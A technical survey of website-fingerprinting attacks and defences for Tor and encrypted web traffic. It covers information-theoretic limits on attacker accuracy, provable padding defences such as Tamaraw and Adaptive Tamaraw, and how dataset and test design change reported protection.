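Suppose defended traffic from 95 sites leaks 3 bits. The error rate is then at least (6.57 − 3 − 1) / 6.55, or about 39%, so no attack can exceed about 61% accuracy. Solving the full inequality instead of replacing h(R) with 1 lowers the limit slightly, to about 60%.

The best attack may do much worse than that. Three bits could narrow the 95 sites down to a group of about 12 that are equally plausible, and the attacker would then be right about 8% of the time. A defence could also leak three bits on average by revealing the site completely on 46% of visits and nothing on the others, and the attacker would then be right about 46% of the time. Veicht and colleagues pair Fano's inequality with a bound by Kovalevskij, which sets a minimum on the ideal attacker's accuracy instead of a maximum. For 3 bits and 95 sites, that minimum is 8%.

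Fano's inequality can also be used to calculate minimum leakage from an attack's measured accuracy. WFCAT identified 59.1% of page loads among 100 sites under Surakav, which is possible only if the traffic carried at least 2.9 bits of information about which site was visited. That is nearly twice what Surakav's designers measured for the single most informative feature, though the two experiments used different settings. Designers who want to protect users need to know the maximum leakage, which attacks cannot establish.

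### Estimating the limit from recorded traffic

Researchers have tried to use samples of defended traffic to estimate the Bayes error or the leakage without relying on a specific attack. One early method counted how often different pages produced the same packet sequence. This is unreliable because network noise means that two loads of the same page rarely match exactly.

Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, used a nearest-neighbour classifier instead, which gives each trace the label of the most similar trace in its training data. A result from 1967 relates this classifier's error rate, R_NN, to the Bayes error:

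R* ≥ R_NN / (1 + √(1 − N · R_NN / (N − 1)))

If the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong about half the time on 95 sites, the Bayes error is at least 29%. No attack on the same data could then exceed 71% accuracy.

This limit is proven only for unlimited data. With a limited sample, the nearest neighbour is often not very near, which raises R_NN and makes the defence look stronger than it is. The result also depends on how the researcher describes each trace. Cherubin's method uses features that experts chose by hand. By the data-processing inequality, features that leave out information can raise the Bayes error but never lower it. The limit therefore applies to attackers who use the same features, but not to those who use the full trace.

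Veicht and colleagues ran Cherubin's tool on 90 traces from each of 100 sites, the most their computer's memory could handle. For one setting of the FRONT defence, the tool put the minimum error for any attacker at 67%. With 4,500 traces per site, the Tik-Tok attack had an error of 16% on the same defence. Even with 90 traces per site, Tik-Tok's error was below the supposed minimum for every defence that does not send packets at a constant rate.

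DeepSE-WF takes its features from two neural networks, one trained on packet directions and the other on directions and times. It removes their final layers so that each network outputs a list of numbers instead of a predicted site. It then applies the nearest-neighbour formula to each network's outputs for traces that were not used in training, and keeps the lower of the two estimates.

The next table shows how much the estimates depend on the amount of data. Each estimate is the lowest that Veicht and colleagues obtained with four network designs. CS-BuFLO is a defence that sends packets at a nearly constant rate.

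| Defence | Estimated Bayes error, 100 traces per site | Estimated Bayes error, 4,500 traces per site | Lowest error of any attack, 4,500 traces per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| WTF-PAD | 24.3% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| FRONT, setting T1 | 46.0% | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| FRONT, setting T2 | 53.6% | 7.1% | 11.1% |
| CS-BuFLO | 68.7% | 67.2% | 80.9% |
| Tamaraw | 83.9% | 85.4% | 93.2% |

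When estimated from 100 traces per site, FRONT appears to guarantee that every attacker fails about half the time, but almost all of that protection disappears with 4,500 traces. The estimates for CS-BuFLO and Tamaraw hardly change, which suggests that more data cannot undo how these defences hide the site.

Veicht and colleagues take the gap between the last two columns as a sign that attacks could improve considerably. The gap is weak evidence, because the formula's estimate is always lower than the nearest-neighbour error it is calculated from. For CS-BuFLO, an estimate of 67.2% corresponds to a nearest-neighbour error of about 89%, which is higher than the best attack's error.

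Veicht and colleagues also tested DeepSE-WF on artificial traffic for which the Bayes error was known. They merged the traces of M page loads and labelled the result with one of the M sites, chosen at random. Even an attacker who recognised every page could only guess which site the label named, so the Bayes error was 1 − 1/M. The estimates exceeded this value, so they again overstated the protection. One likely reason is that the networks used only the first 5,000 packets of merged traces that could exceed 50,000. The researchers accordingly call their result an estimate, not a lower bound.

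### Estimates of information leakage

WeFDE estimates leakage in bits. It starts from about 3,000 hand-chosen features, such as packet counts and burst lengths, and discards those that largely repeat others. For the rest, it fits smooth curves to the data to estimate how likely each combination of values is, both overall and for each site. It then averages

log₂ [ p(φ, y) / (p(φ) · p(y)) ]

over all traces, where φ is the list of feature values and y is the site. The logarithm is zero when the features and the site are unrelated, and grows as the features become more typical of that site.

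Mathews and colleagues applied WeFDE to the defences in their re-evaluation:

| Defence | Estimated leakage | Published percentage | Best attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.569 bits | 100% | 95.1% |
| Blind perturbations | 6.562 bits | 99% | 89.6% |
| DFD | 6.547 bits | 98% | 94.2% |
| FRONT | 6.354 bits | 86% | 81.8% |
| Interspace | 6.235 bits | 79% | 76.1% |
| DynaFlow | 5.729 bits | 56% | 38.3% |
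| TrafficSliver | 5.471 bits | 46% | 5.4% |

The percentages compare 2 to the power of each leakage figure, not the bits themselves, so Interspace's 79% corresponds to 95% of the bits. On this estimate, blind perturbations hide almost nothing, which is consistent with the high accuracy of retrained attackers.

But some of these figures are hard to believe. If TrafficSliver's traffic leaked 5.471 of 6.57 bits, Kovalevskij's bound would guarantee the ideal attacker at least 47% accuracy, yet the best attack reached only 5.4%. The attacks may have missed much of the leaked information, but the estimate is probably also too high. Veicht and colleagues found that WeFDE's combined estimate stayed near the maximum regardless of the defence. It was close to 6.65 bits even for CS-BuFLO, for which DeepSE-WF gave 2.46 bits.

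Estimates can also be too low. Mathews and colleagues repeated the analysis with features from the inner layers of their own attacking networks and obtained 5.685 bits for DFD. But the best attack on DFD was 94.2% accurate, which by Fano's inequality requires at least 5.87 bits. The analysis used only the 50 most informative features, so it may have left out some information the network used.

In the breakdown by feature type, the frequencies of short packet sequences carried about 2.1 bits of information in undefended traffic and 5.8 bits under blind perturbations. This increase is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits the total information but not the amount in each feature. If the estimate is right, the perturbations moved information that was already in the trace into a feature where it is easier to find.

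Cebere, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting*, combine both estimators with five attacks. They study ordinary encrypted browsing without Tor, where the eavesdropper knows the website and wants to know which of 100 pages the user opened. They take the larger of the two leakage estimates and convert the remaining uncertainty into an effective number of plausible pages:

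K* = 2^(H(Y) − larger estimate)

A K* of 20 means the attacker is as uncertain as if 20 pages were equally likely. An approximation of Tamaraw that runs only in the user's browser had a K* of 38.4 on Amazon but 2.5 on the course site Udemy. Its median overhead across the five sites tested was 370% for downloads and 100% for loading time.

Cebere and colleagues state that K* is not a bound, since both estimators may underestimate the leakage. Their own results show that this happened. Under FRONT on Amazon, K* was 16.8, but the right page was among the best attack's top five guesses 87% of the time. A version of Fano's inequality for lists of guesses reads

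H(Y | D) ≤ h(R₅) + (1 − R₅) · log₂ 5 + R₅ · log₂(N − 5)

where R₅ is the share of visits on which all five guesses are wrong. With R₅ at 13% and N at 100, the true number of plausible pages can be at most about 11. Taking the larger of two estimates therefore did not prevent the benchmark from overstating privacy.

### Defences with a proven limit

A proof that covers every attacker has to start from the defence's own rules. Tamaraw sends packets at constant rates and pads each page load to a multiple of a fixed number L, so two loads padded to the same length look identical. The attacker's best strategy is to guess the site that most often produces that length.

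Suppose 100 page loads fall into two groups. Sixty end at 1,000 packets, and the most common site accounts for 15 of them. The other 40 end at 1,100 packets, and the most common site accounts for 20. The best possible attacker is right on 15 + 20 of the 100 loads, or 35%. A larger L merges groups and usually lowers this figure, but requires more dummy packets.

The limit is an average over page loads. If a very large page is the only one in its group, an attacker would identify it every time. The calculation assumes that users visit each site as often as it appears in the data, that the pages have not changed, and that the software keeps to its schedule on a busy network.

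*Effective Attacks and Provable Defenses for Website Fingerprinting* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2014) proposed a defence that makes the pages within a group look alike. It finds a supersequence, which is a packet sequence that contains the sequence of every page in the group, and sends all of it whenever someone visits any of those pages. If one page loads as out, in, in and another as out, in, out, both fit into out, in, in, out with one dummy packet each. With k equally popular pages in a group, the attacker's accuracy is at most 1/k. But the software has to know every page in advance, and pages that change between visits may no longer fit.

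Palette builds similar groups, or anonymity sets, from packet counts. According to *Lightening the Load* (Khajavi and Wang, 2025), it counts the packets in each time slot for every recorded load of a site, then takes the highest count in each slot as the site's profile. For example, counts of 30, 0 and 20 in one load and 10, 25 and 20 in another give a profile of 30, 25 and 20. Palette puts at least k sites with similar profiles in each group and shapes their live traffic towards a common pattern.

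Khajavi and Wang note that Palette has no mathematical bound, although their comparison table marks it as a qualified yes. Grouping k sites would cap accuracy at 1/k only if the sites' shaped traffic were identical, which Palette does not guarantee. The strongest attack Khajavi and Wang list reached 36.4% against Palette. Palette also protects only the sites in its database.

### Lower overhead with anonymity sets

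Adaptive Tamaraw, which Khajavi and Wang presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, combines constant rates with anonymity sets. A page can load in several distinct ways, for example with different advertisements, so they first sort each page's traces into up to six recurring patterns. They then group the patterns into sets with at least k patterns from at least l different pages.

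Each page load starts at Tamaraw's ordinary rates. A classifier inside the defence uses the beginning of the load to identify its anonymity set. If it succeeds, the defence switches to rates that suit that set better, at the same moment for every load in the set.

In tests, an observer who saw the time of the switch and the new rates could identify the set about 96% of the time. The proof therefore assumes that the attacker always knows the set. Loads of the same length look identical within a set, so the calculation used for Tamaraw applies to each set, and the results are averaged over all sets.

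The table compares overheads with those of Tamaraw on the DF dataset, averaged over a range of packet rates:

| k | L | Limit on any attacker's accuracy | Bandwidth overhead, Tamaraw → adaptive | Time overhead, Tamaraw → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | about 75% | 158% → 136% | 83% → 68% |
| 7 | 100 | about 45% | 158% → 144% | 83% → 74% |
| 30 | 1,000 | under 17% | 258% → 248% | 199% → 150% |

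The limit is far above 1/k (14% for k = 7) because a set can contain several patterns from the same page, and differences in length split it into smaller groups. At k = 7 and L = 100, Khajavi and Wang trained four attacks on defended traffic at each of four packet rates. The calculated limits on accuracy were 35% to 43%, and the best attack, RF, came within two to five percentage points of them, which leaves little room for a better attack.

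The proof assumes the classifier puts every load in the right set. In tests, the classifier chose correctly for 81% of loads, chose wrongly for 9%, and never switched for the other 10%. The theorem does not cover such mistakes, but Khajavi and Wang expect them to confuse the attacker further, and the measured accuracies are consistent with that.

Unlike supersequences, Adaptive Tamaraw also works for unfamiliar pages, because it can stay at the ordinary rates. When Khajavi and Wang built the sets from half of the sites and tested on the other half, the calculated limit was 31%. Bandwidth overhead was only two to five percentage points below Tamaraw's at the same cap on delay, so the savings nearly disappeared.

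These defences must add more traffic when delay is more tightly limited. Tamaraw needs at least 279% extra traffic to keep its time overhead under 10%, compared with 124% if the overhead can reach 45%. At the same limits, Adaptive Tamaraw needs 227% and 110% for pages it was trained on.

### Differential privacy for traffic

Differential privacy limits how much any single output can reveal, and doesn't require identical traffic. A randomised defence M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any set O of possible outputs,

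Pr[ M(x) ∈ O ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(x′) ∈ O ]

The two inputs here are streams of application data, and the output is the traffic on the wire. A small ε means the eavesdropper is almost equally likely to see any given traffic pattern whichever stream the user sent.

Under ε-differential privacy, if the streams of N equally likely sites are all neighbours of one another, no website-fingerprinting attacker's accuracy can exceed e^ε / (e^ε + N − 1). For 95 sites, that limit is 2.8% at ε = 1, 18% at ε = 3 and 61% at ε = 5. The guarantee holds under any later computation on the traffic, so an attacker cannot weaken it by using a generative model.

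The strength of the guarantee depends on which streams count as neighbours. If a designer sets the limit at a difference of 100 packets, two pages that differ by 400 packets are four steps apart, and the guarantee for them weakens from ε to 4ε. With ε = 1 and all 95 sites that far apart, the ceiling on the attacker's accuracy rises from 2.8% to 37%. Repeated visits also weaken the guarantee, because the ε of each visit adds to the total.

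NetShaper applies this idea to network traffic. At regular intervals, it measures how much data is waiting, adds random noise to that number, and sends the resulting amount. When the noisy number is too high, it fills the gap with dummy data, and when it is too low, some real data waits. A stricter guarantee needs more noise, which again means more padding and delay.

### Adversarial defences and certified classifiers

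No comparable proof appears in these evaluations for the adversarial and generative defences. Khajavi and Wang list Surakav as having no formal bound. They give 81.5% as the highest accuracy any published attack has reached against it, well above WFCAT's 59.1%. The corresponding figure for Tamaraw is 25.3%. Mathews and colleagues report no bound for blind perturbations. Training a defence against an opponent, as in DeTorrent, would give a bound only if the opponent were the best possible classifier.

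Even estimates are scarce for these defences. Veicht and colleagues left out Mockingbird and Dolos because those two defences protect only packet directions. They also left out blind perturbations because no simulator could apply them to recorded traces.

A defence that uses a neural generator could still have a proven limit on what any attacker can learn, because software that followed a random traffic pattern exactly would reveal little beyond the loading time. But blind perturbations, DeTorrent and Surakav all let the page's real traffic influence what the eavesdropper sees. A proof for any of them would have to limit how much this reveals about the page, for every site and every feature an attacker might use.

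Research on adversarial examples offers another kind of proof, the robustness certificate. A certificate for an input guarantees that a classifier will give the same answer for every altered version within a stated distance of that input. One common method classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a majority vote. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can overturn it. BARS and CertTA provide such certificates for traffic classifiers.

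Certificates are useful when the classifier's owner is the one who needs protection. For example, a company that scans its network for malware wants to know that an intruder cannot evade the scanner by adding a few dummy packets. In website fingerprinting, the classifier belongs to the eavesdropper, so a certificate would protect him from the user's defence. If he could certify correct answers on 70% of traces for up to 50 inserted packets, no perturbation limited to such insertions could push his accuracy below 70%, even if its designer knew every detail of his classifier.

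## How test design changes the measured protection

Nobody has proved a limit on an attacker's accuracy against blind perturbations, DeTorrent or Surakav, so the evidence for these defences comes from experiments. Even when the attacker retrains, other choices in the test design can raise or lower the attacker's measured accuracy by tens of percentage points.

### Loads per site and pages per site

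Holland and colleagues ran the same defences on BigEnough and DF, with overheads of 86% to 99%, and trained Tik-Tok on the defended traffic each time:

| Defence | Tik-Tok accuracy on BigEnough | Tik-Tok accuracy on DF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 97.7% |
| Blind perturbations | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| WTF-PAD | 62.4% | 92.1% |
| FRONT | 42.4% | 85.2% |
| DeTorrent | 31.9% | 79.5% |

The defences rank in the same order on both datasets, but DeTorrent stops about two thirds of identifications on one and about a fifth on the other.

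The first reason Holland and colleagues give is that DF has 1,000 loads per site, compared with 200 in BigEnough, so a classifier can learn more about what survives the padding. The second is that DF contains only home pages, so the traces of a site resemble one another and a padded trace is less likely to pass for another site's. Together, these differences give an attacker who trains on four fifths of the data 800 examples of each page in DF and 16 of each page in BigEnough.

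DeTorrent's padding budget was also smaller on DF, because page loads there are shorter: 1,500 incoming dummy packets, compared with 3,000 on BigEnough. With a budget of 1,500 on BigEnough, Tik-Tok reached 43.8%, so the difference in budget explains perhaps 12 of the 48 points between the datasets. A shortage of training data probably explains some of the rest, since an attacker gains 16 points on BigEnough by training on extra defended copies. Holland and colleagues did not separate this from the effect of subpages, which they could have done by training on only 200 loads per site from DF.

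The more relevant figure depends on what the attacker wants to know. If he wants to detect visits to any page of a large site, his task resembles BigEnough. An attacker interested in one particular page can load it a thousand times, which makes his task more like DF. Shadbeh and colleagues point out that many sensitive resources, such as whistleblower platforms and guides for protesters, are static pages. For visitors to such pages, 79.5% is probably the more relevant figure.

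### Simulated and live traffic

TrafficSliver splits a page load over several circuits, which enter Tor through different relays and meet at the middle relay. It sends a batch of cells over one circuit, then randomly picks the circuit and size for the next batch. Someone who runs one of the entry relays sees only part of the page load. The user's internet provider sees all of it, so TrafficSliver does not protect against the provider.

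Mathews and colleagues tested it in simulation and on the live network. The simulation used GoodEnough, an older dataset with ten pages from each of 50 sites.

| Defended traffic | Sites | Defended copies per trace | Tik-Tok accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50 | 1 | 22% |
| Simulated | 50 | 16 | 41% |
| Collected live | 95 | 1 | 5% |

They offer three explanations for the low live figure:

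- The live dataset had nearly twice as many sites to confuse with one another.
- The circuits had different delays, which disturbed the order and timing of packets in ways the simulator did not reproduce.
- They could not make extra copies of the defended traces, because the live network had already split them.

The differing delays would also protect real users. But the lack of copies was a limit of the experiment, and a determined attacker could overcome it by loading each page more often through TrafficSliver or by writing a better simulator. The 5% figure therefore probably overstates the protection. The 41% figure may understate it, since the simulation left out the noise of a real network.

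Simulators can also give the attacker information that would be unavailable in a real attack. Interspace's simulator produces more precise timestamps than a real network would, and its designer warned that a classifier might exploit them. Mathews et al. and Holland et al. both rounded the timestamps to hundredths of a second before training.

The results of traffic-splitting tests also depend on which part of the traffic the attacker gets. Conflux, which Tor's developers built for speed and not as a defence, prefers whichever circuit has the shorter delay. Shadbeh and colleagues found that a guard on one of the two circuits typically saw 42% of a page load. To imitate an attacker with a fast connection to the user, they then added 128 milliseconds of delay to all competing guards. The typical share rose to 76%, and RF's recall rose from 52% to 88% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. A test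 with an average guard would have missed this increase. TrafficSliver chooses circuits at random, so a faster connection should not give an attacker a larger share of its traffic.

### Rare visits in the open world

Suppose an eavesdropper watches 100,000 page loads, and one in 1,000 is a visit to a monitored site. If he uses the best attack by Mathews and colleagues, which had a recall of 69% against the Interspace defence, he detects 69 of the 100 monitored visits. If he also flags 1% of the other 99,900 page loads, he gets 999 false alarms. His precision is then 69 / (69 + 999), or about 6.5%.

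Mathews and colleagues report a precision of 97% at the same recall. BigEnough contains as many monitored traces as unmonitored ones, and a test with equal numbers would give 97% precision at a false positive rate of about 2.1%. If only one visit in 1,000 went to a monitored site, precision at that rate would be about 3%. The published figure is correct for a user who makes half of their visits to monitored sites.

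Shadbeh and colleagues make the assumption explicit with a measure called r-precision:

π_r = TPR / (TPR + WPR + r · FPR)

Here r is the number of unmonitored visits for each monitored one. TPR is again the share of monitored visits that the attacker assigns to the right site, and WPR is the share assigned to the wrong monitored site. Their main results use r = 10. At that ratio, DF's precision of 95.6% on undefended traffic implies a false positive rate of about 0.3%. With r = 1,000 and the same threshold, its precision would fall to about 21%.

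An attacker can reduce false positives by flagging fewer visits. When Shadbeh and colleagues set DF's threshold so that it flagged about 0.05% of unmonitored traffic, its error rate was still below 25% on over 71% of the monitored pages. An attacker who detected 75% of monitored visits at that false positive rate would have a precision of about 60%, even if only one visit in 1,000 were to a monitored page. The attacker can also train on more background traffic. Using 20,000 unmonitored traces instead of 2,000 cut DF's false positive rate from about 0.8% to 0.2% at a recall of 90%.

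Rare visits to monitored sites therefore protect people mainly from an eavesdropper who searches a large population. If he already suspects someone, and one in ten of that person's visits goes to such a site, the attack on Interspace in the example above would have 88% precision.

The choice of unmonitored pages also matters. At 99% precision, the best attack on the padding program Spring had a recall of 93% on the BigEnough dataset but 41% on GoodEnough. In the closed world, accuracy was instead higher on GoodEnough, at 87.9% compared with 80.0% on BigEnough. Mathews and colleagues attribute the open-world difference to the choice of unmonitored pages. BigEnough's unmonitored pages are home pages, while most of its monitored pages are subpages. GoodEnough takes its unmonitored pages from Reddit links, few of which are likely to lead to home pages. On BigEnough, a classifier may partly be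 separating subpages from home pages, which would make Spring look weaker than it is.

### Real Tor traffic

Most open-world tests use automated browsers for the background traffic too, unlike the guard-relay test by Shadbeh and colleagues. To test whether an attack carries over to another network, the researchers trained it on monitored page loads from a client in Australia and tested it on loads from one in Canada. They also pooled both clients' traffic for training and testing. The table gives F1 scores, using precision at r = 10. All the traffic is undefended. Holmes is a 2024 attack designed to recognise a site before the page has finished loading.

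| Attack | Laboratory (DF dataset) | Trained in Australia, tested in Canada | Both clients pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-fingerprinting | 0.825 | 0.430 | 0.942 |
| DF | 0.945 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.921 | 0.872 | 0.964 |
| RF | 0.964 | 0.046 | 0.974 |
| Holmes | 0.950 | 0.009 | 0.953 |

The best attack was not noticeably weaker with real background traffic than in the laboratory, although automated browsers still made the monitored visits. Cherubin and colleagues got weaker results with genuine Tor traffic, probably because the labels at their exit relay were coarse or because their training sets were small, with as few as ten traces for some sites. Collecting traffic at the exit rather than the guard seems to have mattered less. According to Shadbeh and colleagues, a follow-up by Jansen, Wails and Johnson corrected for this difference and still reached a median F1 of only 0.35.

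RF's low recall is more surprising because RF did well against padding. The two clients' round-trip times to the guard differed by about 150 milliseconds, enough to move packets into different slots, since RF's slots are 44 milliseconds long. With 300-millisecond slots, RF's recall rose from about 1% to 19%, still far below DF's 94%. In a separate test, adding random delays of up to 20 milliseconds between packets cut RF's recall from 98% to 31%, while DF's fell by about three percentage points.

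Tests of defences usually train and test RF under the same network conditions, so they may overstate what an attacker could do without matching those conditions. In the Conflux tests, RF's F1 on Canadian traffic was 0.003 after training in Australia and 0.547 after training in Britain, where the delay differed from Canada's by only about ten milliseconds. Relying on network mismatch for protection would be risky, because a careful attacker can match the conditions.

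### Page boundaries and changing sites

In most datasets, each trace covers one page load. A real eavesdropper sees continuous traffic and has to find where each page load begins and ends. Cui and colleagues note that this is difficult, especially when several pages load at once, and that some attacks estimate the boundaries from gaps in the traffic. Holland and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the boundaries, which they acknowledge favours the attacker. This assumption may hide a benefit of padding, since dummy packets can fill the gap between two page loads.

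Shadbeh and colleagues tested an attacker who cannot see circuit numbers and so cannot separate simultaneous traffic. DF's F1 fell only from 0.939 to 0.920 across networks, and from 0.973 to 0.969 with pooled data. However, the researchers cut the monitored traces using start and end times recorded by the client. The small drop shows that DF can tolerate some unrelated traffic in a trace, but it does not show that an attacker could find where the trace starts and ends.

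Websites also change. Shadbeh and colleagues trained attacks once and then tested them on new traffic from the same client:

| Attack | F1 at the start | After two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF | 0.972 | 0.907 | 0.754 |
| DF | 0.967 | 0.854 | 0.685 |
| Holmes | 0.966 | 0.740 | 0.622 |

Most of the loss was in recall. After six months, the share of monitored visits that DF detected fell from 95% to 58%, while its precision fell from 0.985 to 0.836. An attacker who wants to maintain his accuracy has to collect new training data, which takes more work but no new method. If a test of a defence uses old training data, it needs an undefended baseline with the same time gap. Otherwise, the defence will appear to cause errors that are due to the passage of time.

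RF performed best when sites changed but almost worst when the network changed. In *Beyond a Single Perspective*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested attacks under six conditions, including defences, changing sites, several open tabs and small training sets. They too found that many attacks that did well in one condition did much worse in others. The best attack on undefended laboratory traffic may therefore be a poor choice for testing a defence under realistic conditions.

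### Unequal overheads and weakened attacks

More padding usually lowers an attack's accuracy, so a comparison between defences means little without their overheads. The overhead also depends on how researchers average it. Suppose a defence adds 1,000 dummy cells to each of two page loads, one with 100 cells and the other with 9,900. Total traffic rises by 20%, but the overhead is 1,000% for the small page and about 10% for the large one, an average of about 505%.

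Mathews and colleagues calculated bandwidth overhead both ways on BigEnough:

| Defence | Total overhead | Average overhead per page load |
|---|---|---|
| Blind perturbations | 20% | 370% |
| FRONT | 48% | 339% |
| DFD | 54% | 54% |
| Interspace | 98% | 214% |

FRONT adds half as much traffic as Interspace when measured across all page loads combined, but more when the percentage added to each page load is averaged. The total is more relevant to Tor's capacity, while the average better reflects the effect on small pages. DFD's two figures match because it lengthens every burst by a percentage.

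Holland and colleagues adjusted the rival defences to bring their overheads close to DeTorrent's. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can take a defence outside the settings its designers chose. For example, they had to stretch the recorded times sixfold before padding and shrink them afterwards to get WTF-PAD to 87% overhead on BigEnough. Testing each defence at several overhead levels would show whether the ranking depends on such adjustments.

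Cebere and colleagues warn that mistakes in the attack, such as faulty preprocessing or wrongly scaled inputs, can also lower its accuracy and make a defence look stronger than it is. They propose first finding suitable settings for each defence on the website and protocol under test, then running several attacks and reporting the best score any of them achieves.

The length of a classifier's input is easy to get wrong. If a defence adds several thousand dummy packets, it pushes some real packets past the first 5,000 positions, which are all that DF normally reads. Accuracy then falls even though the information in those packets is still in the traffic. Holland and colleagues doubled the input to 10,000 packets and allowed up to 100 passes through the training data, and these changes helped their attacks.

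### Questions for judging a claimed result

Five questions cover most of these problems:

1. Who trained last, the defender or the attacker?
2. Did the attacker train on the same generator and settings that users would run?
3. How many defended copies of each page load did he train on?
4. What data did the test use, including the number of loads, the kinds of page and the share of monitored visits?
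5. What was the overhead, and did the rival defences have the same?

*STAP* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a useful case because its defence uses adversarial training and the paper explicitly considers attackers who train on defended traffic. STAP runs on a web server and needs no help from the user's software. It uses QUIC, an encrypted transport protocol whose receivers automatically discard padding. For each page load, the server picks other websites whose traffic a classifier tends to confuse with its own. It predicts a sequence of packet sizes in the style of each site, then pads or inserts packets to match. It does this in layers, each altering the output of the one before.

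The table gives open-world results for pages loaded in a Chromium browser. AppSniffer and NeuTic are the attacking classifiers, and Minipatch is a defence that inserts blocks of dummy packets to fool neural networks.

| Defence | Bandwidth overhead | AppSniffer, true positive rate | NeuTic, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| Minipatch | 19.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| WTF-PAD | 45.2% | 63.1% | 72.2% |
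| FRONT | 67.0% | 56.3% | 65.5% |
| STAP, four layers | 40.2% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| STAP, seven layers | 64.2% | 38.7% | 49.0% |

The attacker trained after the defender. In the threat model, he visits the defended websites, collects their traffic and trains on it. The results fit this, because NeuTic did better under Minipatch than without a defence, which would be odd for a classifier that had not been trained on Minipatch's padding.

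The attacker collects data from the servers that run STAP, so that data is perturbed by the same models as ordinary visitors' traffic. Huang and colleagues used AppSniffer as the opponent when they trained those models, so NeuTic is the only attack in the test that played no part in the training. NeuTic did better than AppSniffer against STAP on the browser traffic.

Huang and colleagues do not report training the attacker on several defended copies of each page load. Doing so would probably help the attacker, because STAP chooses its target sites partly at random and such copies have helped attackers against other randomised defences.

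The weakest part of the test is its small amount of data. The browser dataset has 200 loads for each of 100 sites, and Huang and colleagues used half of them to build the perturbation models. That left 100 per site for both training and testing the attacks, a tenth of what the DF dataset offers. Their two other datasets left only 50 and 60. An attacker could collect more by visiting the sites more often. The test also assumes that users open one website at a time, and its adversary model relies more on packet sizes than on timing, because congestion disturbs timing. The attacks did not include RF or Tik-Tok.

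Huang and colleagues ran each competing defence at the settings its paper recommends, so the overheads range from 19% to 67%. FRONT and the seven-layer version of STAP can be compared more fairly because their overheads are similar, at 67.0% and 64.2%. The better attack identified 65.5% of monitored visits under FRONT and 49.0% under STAP. This is reasonable evidence that STAP beats FRONT when both run on the server and the attacker has little training data. It is much weaker evidence that STAP would still hide half of the visits from an attacker with ten times the data.
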